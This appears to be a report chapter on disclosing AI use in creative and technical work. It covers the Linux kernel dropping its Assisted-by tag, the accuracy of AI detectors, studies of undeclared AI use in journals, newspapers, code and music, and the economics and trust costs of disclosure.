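On 1 July 2026 Brauner (2026), another maintainer, proposed cutting the model's name, so that the example would read:

```
Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse
```

Brauner complained that the kernel's permanent history had become free advertising for AI companies. He would have preferred to drop the disclosure requirement, because most people outside the core group of contributors ignored it. But the short tag would still prompt reviewers to look carefully.

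The next day Jeff Layton proposed a patch to remove the requirement (Pinchart, 2026, replies to it). He argued that the information was unreliable and that nobody had explained what it was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), who maintains the kernel's stable releases, answered that the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas. He could ask contributors if he suspected undeclared use of AI, and said "that's on them" if they lied.

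Kernel developers adopted the short version at first. On 22 July Corbet (2026), who maintains the documentation, circulated Brauner's patch to see whether there was a consensus. He said that at least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches before applying them, and asked whether the shorter tag would be enough to stop this. Several developers approved the change, and the maintainers merged it. By September the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* gave the tag as "Assisted-by: LLM".

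A few weeks later, on 8 October, about 30 leading Linux kernel developers met in Prague for the annual Maintainers Summit and agreed to drop the tag for AI-assisted changes. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes so far in version 7.3 carried it, or about 10%. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now used language models. Corbet told the meeting to enforce the rule or abandon it. Another maintainer half-joked that the kernel needed a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead, and a colleague said he would find one useful for deciding whom to spend time helping.

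Kroah-Hartman changed his mind and supported the removal, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Pinchart still wanted the project to set clear expectations about AI. Torvalds replied sarcastically that the project might as well forbid compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, to make developers prove they understood their work. That is a good argument against banning AI but a weaker one against disclosure, since a contributor who names a tool can still use it.

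By 5 November the Linux kernel documentation no longer had a section on the tag, though it kept the rule that only humans may sign off. Maintainers still want to know how contributors produced a patch, and participants at the summit suggested that contributors explain this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. A separate guide to generated content, which in July still included a request that contributors disclose their tools, was to stay unchanged. Reviewers may therefore still get a self-declaration, but it no longer has to appear in the kernel's permanent history.

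### A rule that only honest people follow

Vlastimil Babka (2026) said in the July discussion that nobody could enforce the tag. A contributor could deny using AI even when a patch had many signs of it, and the maintainer would have no definite proof. He thought this had probably already happened in the memory-management code.

An honest contributor had to learn the rule, add the tag and face any hostility from people who dislike AI, while someone who wanted to slip careless AI code past a reviewer would leave the tag out. Some contributors knew the rule but didn't disclose their AI use, partly because they feared that hostility, according to Linux Stans. Torvalds worried that a compulsory tag might scare people away from useful tools.

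The Linux experiment doesn't fully test this argument, because hardly anyone tried to enforce the rule. Few maintainers asked contributors about AI, and Corbet had found that not knowing the rules was one of the biggest reasons people broke them. Pinchart suggested publicising the requirement, expecting coding agents to add the tag themselves, and supporting maintainers who challenged contributors who refused. The 10% figure may also understate compliance, since at least one maintainer was deleting contributors' tags.

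Stoakes (2026) argued that even a partial label was useful because it made the labelled patches easier to deal with. He was right about those patches, but reviewers could infer almost nothing from a missing tag. If half of the 18,533 changes had involved AI, about 7,380 of the 16,649 without a tag would have been AI-assisted. A missing tag should then have lowered a reviewer's estimate of the probability that a patch involved AI only from 50% to 44%. If AI had helped with 90% of the changes, the estimate should have fallen only from 90% to 89%.

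Stoakes also hoped the tags would give some data on how many bugs patches had with and without AI. But the untagged group would have included thousands of undeclared AI patches, so the comparison could easily have misled people. *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (Constantin, 2026) suggested a similar use in September, when Torvalds joked that AI was to blame for an unusually large test release, but a count of the tags would have shown mainly who was willing to add them.

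Stricter rules face the same difficulty because they depend on contributors admitting that they used AI, unless a reviewer can recognise AI code by reading it. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and the operating system NetBSD accepts them only with written approval from its core developers.

### Responsibility, testing and review

Under the kernel's remaining rules, the person who signs off a patch is responsible for it whether she wrote it, copied it or prompted an AI to write it. If the code fails, she risks her reputation and maintainers may refuse her next patch, but she doesn't have to pay for the damage, because the kernel's licence disclaims any warranty. A company that sells software can face stronger consequences, such as refunds or lawsuits. If *The Ferry House* deleted players' saved games, the players could demand refunds no matter who wrote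 the faulty function.

Reviewers can also judge code without knowing where it came from. In October Torvalds submitted patches meant to relieve a bottleneck when many processors read the same file. Anthropic's Claude Code had written the implementation and tests under his direction. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), reviewers found a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations, and Torvalds handed further development to a colleague. They caught the fault by examining the code, but they also knew that Torvalds had submitted the patches and that AI had written them, so the episode isn't evidence of how closely they would have read an unlabelled patch from a stranger.

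Rostedt's original reason for a label was that reviewers have limited time and should spend more of it on AI code. Automated review weakens that reason. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes Sashiko, a bot that reviews kernel patches, and an arrangement to run several leading models on each patch so that one model's invented faults are easier to weed out. If every patch gets this review, contributors can't avoid it by hiding their use of AI. *The Tag They Had to Invent*, by Cafe Bedouin, quotes the Sashiko project's published claim that the bot finds 53.6% of a set of bugs that human reviewers had missed and others later had to fix. That means it missed nearly half of them, and the figure doesn't count false alarms.

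Responsibility and review probably protect the security of code better than a label does. An attacker can exploit a flaw no matter who introduced it, and a tester can look for it in the finished program. A label may help direct a reviewer's attention, but a careful reviewer would have to check unlabelled code as well. The same reasoning applies, up to a point, to the Japanese text of *The Ferry House*. If a fluent translator checked and corrected every line, knowing that a machine wrote the first draft would add little for most players who wanted readable Japanese.

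This approach does much less for a reader who wants a novel by a human author. The named author can accept full responsibility for every error and libel in a book that a chatbot wrote, and an editor can confirm that the prose is good. The reader has still not bought what she wanted, and no test of the text can show this. Kernel maintainers can ignore this problem because they want code that works, but some readers are paying partly for a book written by a person.

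Copyright creates a similar difficulty for a business that buys pictures or code. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes US Copyright Office guidance that people can claim protection for their own contributions to a work containing AI material, and should identify those contributions when they register it. LPAR argues that without the tag, nobody will be able to tell which parts of Linux AI generated or enforce the kernel's licence in the United States. That goes further than the guidance, which lets people claim the parts they wrote. The old tag could not have separated those parts, because it applied to a whole patch and was missing from most patches.

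The worry about copyright is reasonable, though. A studio that buys a character design may need to stop competitors from copying it, and if AI generated the design, US law may give the studio no copyright to enforce. A promise from the seller to cover the studio's losses wouldn't create one. The studio needs to know before it pays which parts a person made, and usually only the seller can tell it. Sweeney's exception for licensing marketplaces covers this case, as does the form itch.io requires for art and sound packs.

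## How much AI use goes undeclared, and how anyone can tell

Stores, journals and studios that buy artwork depend on makers to declare their use of AI. To find out how often makers don't, a researcher needs to know how many works in a collection involved AI and how many of those carry a declaration. Declarations are easy to count, but the researcher has to estimate AI use from evidence other than the label, and every kind has errors.

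Three problems affect the published studies of undeclared AI use. Some authors whose papers show signs of AI didn't use it, some used it in ways their journal's rules exempted, and some declared it where the researchers didn't look. If a researcher found signs of AI in 200 papers and declarations in ten of them, any of these problems could make it wrong to report that 95% of the AI use was undeclared.

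### Three kinds of evidence

A detector examines one work at a time and typically gives it a label such as "human", "mixed" or "AI", sometimes with a level of confidence. Researchers can run it on thousands of works, then read the flagged ones to see whether they carry a declaration.

Statistical methods can estimate the share of AI text in a whole collection without classifying any single work. Suppose a word appears in 10 of every 1,000 abstracts written by people and 210 of every 1,000 written by AI. If it appears in 50 of every 1,000 abstracts published this year, a mixture of 80% human and 20% AI abstracts would explain the figure, since 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 210 = 50. In practice, estimates combine many words. They assume that people's vocabulary has stayed the same, so they will be too high if researchers have picked up words from chatbots.

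AI tools can also leave traces. A coding agent may add its name to each change it makes, or a project may contain a settings file for the agent. These traces produce few false alarms, but many tools leave none, so counting traces gives only a minimum estimate of AI use.

### How often detectors are wrong

A detector can flag human work as AI (a false alarm) or pass AI work as human (a miss). The best text detectors now give very few false alarms but can miss a lot of AI editing. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram, a commercial detector that the AI conference NeurIPS used to screen its position papers this year. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, or 0.02%. It passed as fully human 26.5% of the AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences and 45.2% of those in the health sciences.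 Its miss rate depended strongly on which version of a language model had rewritten the abstracts.

Detectors recognise AI-generated text more easily than human drafts polished by a chatbot. In a test reported in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts. However, a detector with a true error rate of 1.5% would still get 200 texts in a row right about one time in 20. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), which collects marketing claims, reports that Pangram's maker has advertised 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text. That figure would badly mislead a buyer who applied it to human drafts polished by a chatbot.

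General-purpose models can now detect AI-written text for less money than a specialised detector such as Pangram. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that such models raised almost no false alarms on 9,687 English documents known to be written by people. One system flagged 0.5% of 812 more recent news articles that Pangram had classed as human, though some of those articles may have been AI-written. Screening 1,000 documents cost $27 with one of the models and $376 with Pangram.

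False alarms become more common when researchers try to catch partial AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false alarms when it counted only GPTZero's "AI" label, but the rate rose about tenfold when it also counted "mixed" and lower-confidence results. A store that wanted to catch writers who used AI for a few paragraphs would falsely accuse many more writers.

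AI use is harder to detect in code. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that seven text detectors worked poorly on program code. Detectors built for code do better, but according to *AICD Bench* (2026) they still perform poorly on models, programming languages and kinds of program that weren't in their training data. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) tested a code detector on programs written before AI assistants were common. It wrongly flagged 17.33% of single lines and between 8.89% and 9.90% of longer blocks. Its false-alarm rate for whole files was roughly a tenth as high. If the developers of *The Ferry House* had written 5,000 lines by hand, a detector with the single-line error rate would wrongly flag about 870 of them, making it hard to find the function they did paste in.

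Music detectors are very accurate on clean recordings from generators they were trained on. *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026) used five detectors trained on songs from one version of Suno, a music generator. Each scored above 98% on F1, a measure that falls if a detector misses AI songs or flags human ones. But *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that simple processing can lower accuracy. Detectors also still struggle with generators they weren't trained on. *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a new set of test recordings, checks for that weakness by leaving one generator out of the training data. It also includes music that people and AI made together, like the singer's recording with an AI guitar part, which falls on the border between the recording industry's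 two marks.

### What a flag is worth

How far to trust a flag depends on how common AI works are in the collection as well as on the detector. Let `p` be the share of works that AI made, `s` the detector's sensitivity (the share of AI works it flags) and `f` its false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are correct is:

```
s × p / (s × p + f × (1 - p))
```

For a detector with 99% sensitivity and 1% false alarms, 10,000 works would give these results:

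| Works made by AI | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
| 900 (9%) | 891 | 91 | 91% |
| 100 (1%) | 99 | 99 | 50% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. The last row includes so many human works that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces as many false alarms as correct flags. If a journal punished every flagged author in that case, half of them would have been wrongly flagged.

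False alarms also inflate estimates of undeclared use. An author who used no AI has nothing to declare, so every false alarm looks like concealed use. In the last row, even if all 100 AI users had declared their use, 99 of the 198 flagged works would carry no declaration. A study that treated every flagged work as AI use would report that half of the AI use was undeclared, when the true figure was zero.

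Misses make the total amount of AI use look too small. Suppose a detector has 65% sensitivity, close to Pangram's results on rewritten abstracts, and a false-alarm rate of 0.02%. If AI had rewritten 9% of a journal's abstracts, it would flag only 5.9% of them. A researcher who knew both error rates could correct for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and dividing by the difference between the two rates:

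```
(0.0587 - 0.0002) / (0.65 - 0.0002) = 0.09
```

In practice, a detector's sensitivity is the hard part to estimate, because it depends on which models the authors used and how much of the text they let AI rewrite, which only the authors know.

### Research papers

Academic publishing has the most evidence on undeclared use, because thousands of journals have rules about declaring AI and their papers are available to study. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) examined the policies of 5,114 journals. About 70% had a policy on authors' use of AI, and nearly all of those required disclosure. The paper then statistically estimated the AI content in 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025, mainly from their abstracts. The estimated AI content grew at much the same rate in journals with and without policies.

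A full-text search of a smaller set of papers found that only 76 of the 75,172 published since 2023 disclosed AI help with the writing, or about 0.1%. Only 0.01% of papers carried such a disclosure at the start of 2023, but by the first three months of 2025 the share had reached 0.43%. In those three months, an estimated one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed statistical signs of it.

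The ratio of 40 to 1 is less exact than it sounds. He and Bu divided the estimated proportion of AI content (which must have been about 17%) by the share of papers with a disclosure, and these aren't quite the same kind of quantity. They looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, but some journals ask for them in a separate statement before the references or in the submission system. They also couldn't distinguish papers that AI had drafted from those in which it had only polished the language, a use that some journals may not require authors to declare.

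The finding about policies has different weaknesses. He and Bu didn't know when each journal had introduced its rules, so some of the papers may have been written before the rules existed. A disclosure rule could also work perfectly without reducing AI use, since it only requires authors to disclose that use. The 76 disclosures are more relevant, and about two-thirds of them were in journals with a policy, much the same as the share of journals that had one. That gives no sign that a written policy alone made authors more open, though 76 papers are too few to be sure.

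Alex Glynn, who studies research literacy at the University of Louisville, told Bradford for *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that He and Bu took a better approach than some by checking their estimate in several ways. Glynn expects the real amount of undisclosed use to be higher than they estimated.

Some publishers put the question to every author. The JAMA Network's medical journals have done so since August 2023, and BMJ Group since April 2024. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, counted the answers for the JAMA Network, and AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, did the same for BMJ. Other researchers have run detectors on similar papers:

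| Papers | Period | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82,829 submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals | September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% | Authors who declared AI use |
| 25,114 submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals | April to November 2024 | 5.7% | Authors who declared AI use |
| 11,959 abstracts submitted to 10 cancer journals | 2024 | 23% | Abstracts that a detector flagged |

The JAMA Network figure kept rising, reaching 5.97% by October 2025, according to Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), which reposts a MedPage Today report.

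AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7% with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. Their later journal article, *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), gives a wider range of 28% to 76%. But those surveys asked about research in general, so an honest scientist who used AI on one paper in five would answer yes to the survey and declare AI use on only one submission in five.

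The journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) offer a better comparison because the detector was run on actual manuscripts. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale first tried the detector on 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT existed, and it wrongly flagged 40 (0.22%). False alarms therefore explain hardly any of the 23% flagged in 2024. If BMJ's authors used AI as often as AACR's, roughly one in four declared it. This estimate is loose because the flagged share varied from 12% to 33% even among AACR's own journals, and the detector couldn't distinguish AI editing or translation from text that AI wrote from scratch.

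In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for both AI text and disclosures in the same articles, which avoided comparing different journals. They ran the detector Originality.AI on 7,251 articles that *JAMA Network Open* published between January 2022 and March 2025. It flagged 195 as probably containing more than 10% AI text, and six of those (3.1%) disclosed it. Another nine articles disclosed AI help but weren't flagged, either because the detector missed the AI text or because there was too little to pass the 10% threshold.

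This detector gave more false alarms than Pangram. Before generative AI became popular, it flagged up to 2.2% of articles in a month. If its false-alarm rate averaged 1%, about 70 of the 195 flags would be wrong. Even then, only six of the remaining 125 articles, or about 5%, would have disclosed their AI use, so false alarms can't explain most of the missing disclosures. False alarms matter less in the most recent month, March 2025, when the detector flagged 11.3% of articles.

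Readers may see fewer declarations than editors do. Perlis and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions to *JAMA Network Open*, but Wolfrath and colleagues found a disclosure in only 0.2% of its published articles. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation. About half of the period Wolfrath and colleagues studied came before the journal began asking about AI use, and they counted only help with the text from models they had listed by name, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Declared AI use was also more common in manuscripts that editors rejected before review, according to the report that Awesome Capital reposted. It would still be worth checking whether every declaration made to editors appears in the published article, where readers can see it.

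More recent papers show the same pattern. NTU's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) reports that one researcher analysed biomedical papers from 2025 and that Pangram flagged at least one passage in 12.4% of them. *Lexical Diffusion* found that 28 of 633 research articles (4.4%) in an ophthalmology journal from January 2024 to May 2026 disclosed AI writing help.

### Newspapers

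*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used the AI-text detector Pangram to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged 9.1% of them, labelling 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. It flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

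The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Seven carried a disclosure of AI use, so 96.5% of the authors had disclosed nothing. The study's separate finding that 94% of publishers disclosed nothing is based on the newspapers' general policies. Twelve of the 200 newspapers had a public policy that allowed AI, two had one that banned it, and 186 had none that the researchers could find. A newspaper could therefore count as having disclosed AI use even if its flagged article carried no label.

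Pangram's makers have an interest in these results, since two of the study's authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, wrote the detector's technical report, and the study lists Pangram Labs as an affiliation. The paper includes checks that don't depend on trusting the company. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles published before ChatGPT's release, a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, about 170 of the roughly 17,000 flags in the main sample would be wrong, or 1%. GPTZero matched Pangram's label on 98.4% of a set of articles Pangram had labelled human, but on only 78.4% of those it had labelled AI-generated. The researchers attribute this to the detectors' different handling of mixed text. The exact size of the 9.1% is therefore less certain than the low false-alarm rate alone would imply.

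A flag also doesn't show who used the AI. In one case, Pangram classed an article as human-written but found signs of AI in a quotation, which someone had probably given the reporter ready-made. A reporter in that position could honestly declare that she had used no AI.

AI detectors may miss machine translation in a game like *The Ferry House*. Russell and colleagues translated 300 English articles into 12 languages with GPT-4.1 and ran the detector again. The detector generally rated the translations as less AI-made than the originals, and a small check suggested that human-written articles still counted as human after machine translation. A detector might therefore class the game's Japanese text as human because a person wrote the English script, and a store would have no reason to question an empty form.

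### Software

Software developers often leave a public history of their work, so researchers can look for traces without judging the code itself. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million code repositories. They looked for four kinds of trace:

- a change, or "commit", made from an account that belongs to the AI agent
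- a line in the commit message that names the agent
- a tag that the agent adds to the developer's own name
- a settings file for the agent somewhere in the project

For the coding agent Claude Code, the first two methods together found 850,157 commits up to the autumn of 2025. Only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%, came from the agent's own account. Many earlier studies relied on a single kind of trace. A study that counted only commits from agents' accounts would have missed nearly all of these, even though most of them credited Claude in the commit message.

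Some tools leave almost no record of their use. The researchers found settings files for the code editor Cursor in 28,909 projects and for a competitor, Windsurf, in 3,601, but could not attribute any commits to either. A settings file shows only that somebody prepared to use the tool. Of the projects with Claude's settings files, 63.6% also had commits that credited Claude at around the same time. In the others, developers may never have used Claude, or may have used it without crediting it.

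Where researchers look also affects which tools they find. An independent count of pull requests, or proposed changes, found 814,522 from OpenAI's Codex and 5,137 from Claude Code. Among commits, Claude Code outnumbers Codex, which has 843. Projects often condense a pull request into one commit when they accept it, so a developer's disclosure in the pull request may be missing from the project's history.

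Khosravani and Mockus checked 495 detections by hand, so most of the traces they counted are probably genuine. They can't estimate total AI use, because code that a developer pastes in from a chatbot leaves none of the four kinds of trace they counted.

*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) counted AI disclosures in 11 quantum-computing projects and eight other scientific projects written in Python. In the first nine months of 2026, contributors disclosed AI use in 0.43% of pull requests at the median quantum project and 4.56% at the median of the other scientific projects. In a separate survey of people who work with quantum software, 715 of the 917 who answered the question (78%) said they used AI for quantum tasks. The survey counted everyone who uses AI at all, so the share of pull requests involving AI need not be close to 78%, but it is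 hard to believe that it is as low as 0.43%.

All eight mainstream projects ask about AI on their pull request forms, while only three of the 11 quantum projects do. That may explain the tenfold difference. But the two groups differ in other ways, and Li and colleagues found more variation within each group than between them. A single person can also dominate a project's figures. In one project, half of this year's commits carried a disclosure, and one maintainer had written 1,107 of the 1,145 commits with disclosures over the project's history.

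### Music

Deezer, a French streaming service, announced in July 2026 that AI music had passed 50% of new uploads for the first time, according to a reference in *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection* (2026). To calculate what share of those AI tracks went undeclared, someone would also have to publish how many of them their suppliers had declared. Apple's compulsory tags could eventually make that calculation possible on its own service.

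The AI-generated share of uploads is also a poor measure of how many musicians use AI. Someone who uploads 1,000 generated songs in a week adds as many tracks as 100 bands that each release a ten-track album.

Trends in detected AI music can also mislead. In the broadcasting study, the five detectors gave low scores to music released before the summer of 2024, when the version of Suno they were trained on came out. Scores then rose sharply among the artists with the most flagged tracks, and later fell again. Those artists may have gone back to making their own music, or they may have moved to newer generators whose output was harder for the detectors to identify. A service that relied on one outdated detector could report that AI music was declining while it was still growing.

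### What raises disclosure

Disclosure is most common where the tool writes it. Claude Code can add a line to the commit message naming Claude as co-author, and the programming service Replit automatically saves generated code with the message "Generated by Replit". By the end of 2024, Khosravani and Mockus could find 385,668 Replit commits from that message, but none for Cursor. Replit disclosed AI use for its users, while Cursor users had to remember to write a note themselves, so the gap is no reason to think that Replit's users are more honest.

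Asking each author a direct question probably helps too. In May 2025, 4.2% of authors who submitted papers to the JAMA Network declared AI use, about ten times the 0.43% that He and Bu had found in published papers a few months earlier. Part of the difference may come from the authors' medical field, their willingness to tell an editor something they wouldn't print, or uses such as data analysis that He and Bu didn't count. A fair test would show the question to a random half of a journal's authors and give the other half only the written policy.

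The AI-text detector Pangram flagged about 4.6% of opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* in the summer of 2025, compared with 0.7% of other articles. Many of the flagged opinion pieces came from guests such as politicians and executives, and hardly any from regular columnists. Russell and colleagues suggest that editors ask writers for a statement about AI use when they submit an article.

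Authors also need to know which uses they must declare. The JAMA Network asks them to declare AI that edits a manuscript but exempts checks of "grammar, spelling, and similar". *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* found that AI tools gave almost identical results when asked to do each of these jobs. The REAL scale has the same unclear boundary between correcting and editing. Glynn wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing", because nobody can say where it ends. That would make the rule easier to follow, but it would also require declarations on many papers in which AI had only corrected the English.

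About 94% of JAMA Network authors were still declaring no AI use in late 2025. They had to answer a direct question about it to submit a paper, so they can't all have overlooked the rule. Many had probably used no AI, or only the exempt kind, and others may have worried about what an editor would think if they said yes.

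## Whether makers gain or lose by declaring AI use

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, hiding an unwelcome fact doesn't help a seller. Buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent, so nearly every seller ends up declaring, an effect economists call unravelling. If this happened with AI use, stores would hardly need disclosure rules.

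### Five makers and a suspicious buyer

Suppose five makers each sell one game, and AI did 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the work. Buyers will pay $20 for a game made entirely by people, $10 for one made entirely by AI, and something in between for a mixture. They can't tell the games apart by playing them. Each maker can declare the true percentage or say nothing, but can't lie.

If nobody declares, buyers assume the average of 50% and pay $15 for any of the games. The maker who used no AI could get $20 by declaring, and the 25% maker could get $17.50, so both declare. Buyers can now work out that the three silent games average 75%, and they pay less for silence:

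| Round | Makers still silent | What buyers assume | Price of a silent game | Who gains by declaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 50% | $15.00 | 0% and 25% |
| 2 | 50%, 75%, 100% | 75% | $12.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 75%, 100% | 87.5% | $11.25 | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | $10.00 | Nobody |

The last maker gets $10 whether she declares or not, and buyers can infer the truth from her silence.

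The result depends on three conditions. The first is that declaring is cheap. If it cost $2 a copy, perhaps because the maker had to pay an auditor, the 75% maker would keep $10.50 by declaring and $11.25 by staying silent. The two makers who used the most AI would then both stay silent.

Buyers also have to be suspicious of unlabelled games. If they kept assuming 50% for every unlabelled game, the price of those games would stay at $15. The 75% maker would then earn $2.50 more per copy by saying nothing than by telling the truth, and the 100% maker would earn $5 more.

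Finally, buyers must be able to rely on what makers declare. Suppose makers can write "0%" on any game without penalty, and all five do. Once buyers realise this, they ignore the label and go back to paying $15 for every game. The maker who used no AI loses $5 a copy, because buyers can't tell her true label from the four false ones. The 75% maker could still admit to 75%, and buyers would probably believe her, but she would get $12.50 instead of $15.

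While buyers still believe the labels, a false "0%" earns the all-AI maker an extra $10 a copy. If she expects to sell 1,000 copies and has a 5% chance of being caught, only a penalty of at least $200,000 would make lying unprofitable. The example also assumes everyone agrees on each game's percentage, which no existing AI label can guarantee.

### Salad dressing before and after the law

The American salad dressing market came close to meeting these conditions. Adding a nutrition panel was cheap, and a laboratory could check the fat figure, but most manufacturers could choose whether to print a panel until the rules under the 1990 Act took effect. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) used label information and supermarket scanner records from before and after the change.

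While panels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings didn't. Unravelling had therefore begun but stopped early. Dressings without a panel still varied widely in fat, whereas the theory predicts that only the very fattest would lack one. Once the panel became compulsory, sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly.

Some shoppers had probably assumed that the unlabelled dressings highest in fat were closer to average. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about every unlabelled bottle, the new panels would have given them no reason to stop buying those dressings. Shoppers' tastes may also have changed over the same years, so the law may not explain the whole fall. Mathios concluded that a compulsory label can affect what people buy even where companies already have a cheap and credible way to disclose. Uptake of Australia's voluntary Health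 Star label has similarly stalled.

AI labels are harder to verify than fat labels because no laboratory can check them. If disclosure of fat content by some makers did not push all the others to disclose, disclosure of AI use is unlikely to spread further.

### How people read silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unravelling in a two-player laboratory game. The sender had private information that the receiver needed, and could reveal or withhold it but couldn't lie. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the silence.

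The senders' predictions of how receivers would act were accurate on average, and how much the senders withheld depended strongly on those predictions. By the same logic, a game developer who expects players to overlook an empty AI form has a good reason to leave it empty.

Feedback is also scarce for AI labels. A player who wrongly takes an unlabelled game for human-made will probably never find out, so she has no reason to become more suspicious. Long's *The Disclosure Dilemma* reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which readers of professional-quality public health messages didn't suspect AI when nobody disclosed it.

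Labelling some works may change how people see unlabelled ones. Buyers might treat an unlabelled book as human-made, or they might become warier of every book. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, cites research on what it calls the "Replicant Effect", in which people lose trust in AI-written content when they believe they are looking at a mixture of human and AI work. It argues that any book on Amazon can come under suspicion.

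Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether buyers think the labels are complete. An experiment could show one group a shop without labels and another group the same shop with labels on half of its AI games. Researchers would then ask both groups about the games that had no label in either shop.

### What an admission costs

A maker who admits using AI may lose trust, sales or good ratings. This loss is the disclosure penalty. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, ran 13 experiments on whether people trust someone less after she discloses AI use, and trust fell in all of them. A University of Arizona report, Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, puts the number of participants at more than 5,000 and gives three of the results:

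- Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he or she used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a company 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less after a disclosure.

Trust still fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a person had reviewed the output. It also fell among participants who often used AI themselves, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. A 20% loss of trust needn't mean 20% fewer sales, though, since a client may trust a designer less and still like the picture.

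A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, found that disclosing AI use made a person's way of working seem less typical, which made the person seem less committed and less authentic. If that explains the penalty for disclosure, the penalty may shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. Schilke and Reimann think it may, but the reaction of frequent AI users suggests that familiarity alone isn't enough to shrink it.

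Hiding AI use carries a risk too. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when someone else exposed it. In Long's study, disclosing AI use at the start made health messages less credible, and readers retained 17% less of the information, but the institution behind the messages kept its credibility. When readers learned of the AI use only afterwards, they thought the source much less trustworthy.

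A maker who cares only about her reputation can compare the two losses. Declaring is the better choice on average if:

```
chance of exposure > loss from declaring / loss from exposure
```

Suppose that declaring AI use lowers trust in a maker by 20 points, and being exposed for not declaring it lowers trust by 30. Declaring then preserves more trust on average only if the chance of exposure is above 67%. If exposure lowers trust by 80 points, that threshold falls to 25%. A studio that leaves a chatbot's reply on a background screen may well face a chance that high, but a novelist who carefully edits generated prose probably doesn't.

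### The same work under different labels

People might also rate AI works lower because the works are worse. *Know Your Author* (2026), a study of short fiction, points out that much of the research compares different human and AI works, which mixes the effect of the label with the effect of quality. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that attach different labels to the same work.

Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, gave 556 people and 13 AI models passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions written by GPT-4. The passages had no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. Both groups favoured passages labelled as human, so they were not judging the writing alone.

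The bias was stronger in the AI models than in people. In a second study, 14 AI models judged one another's writing and showed a bias of 25.8 percentage points towards the human label. A publisher who let a language model see authors' declarations when sorting submissions might therefore unintentionally penalise those who were honest about using AI.

Experiments with pictures have had similar results. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes one in which 565 people saw identical paintings labelled "AI-generated" or "human-created". They gave the "AI-generated" ones lower scores for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning. The preference for work labelled as human-made is older than today's language models. In an earlier experiment that the same study cites, readers preferred news articles labelled as human-written to identical ones labelled as computer-written.

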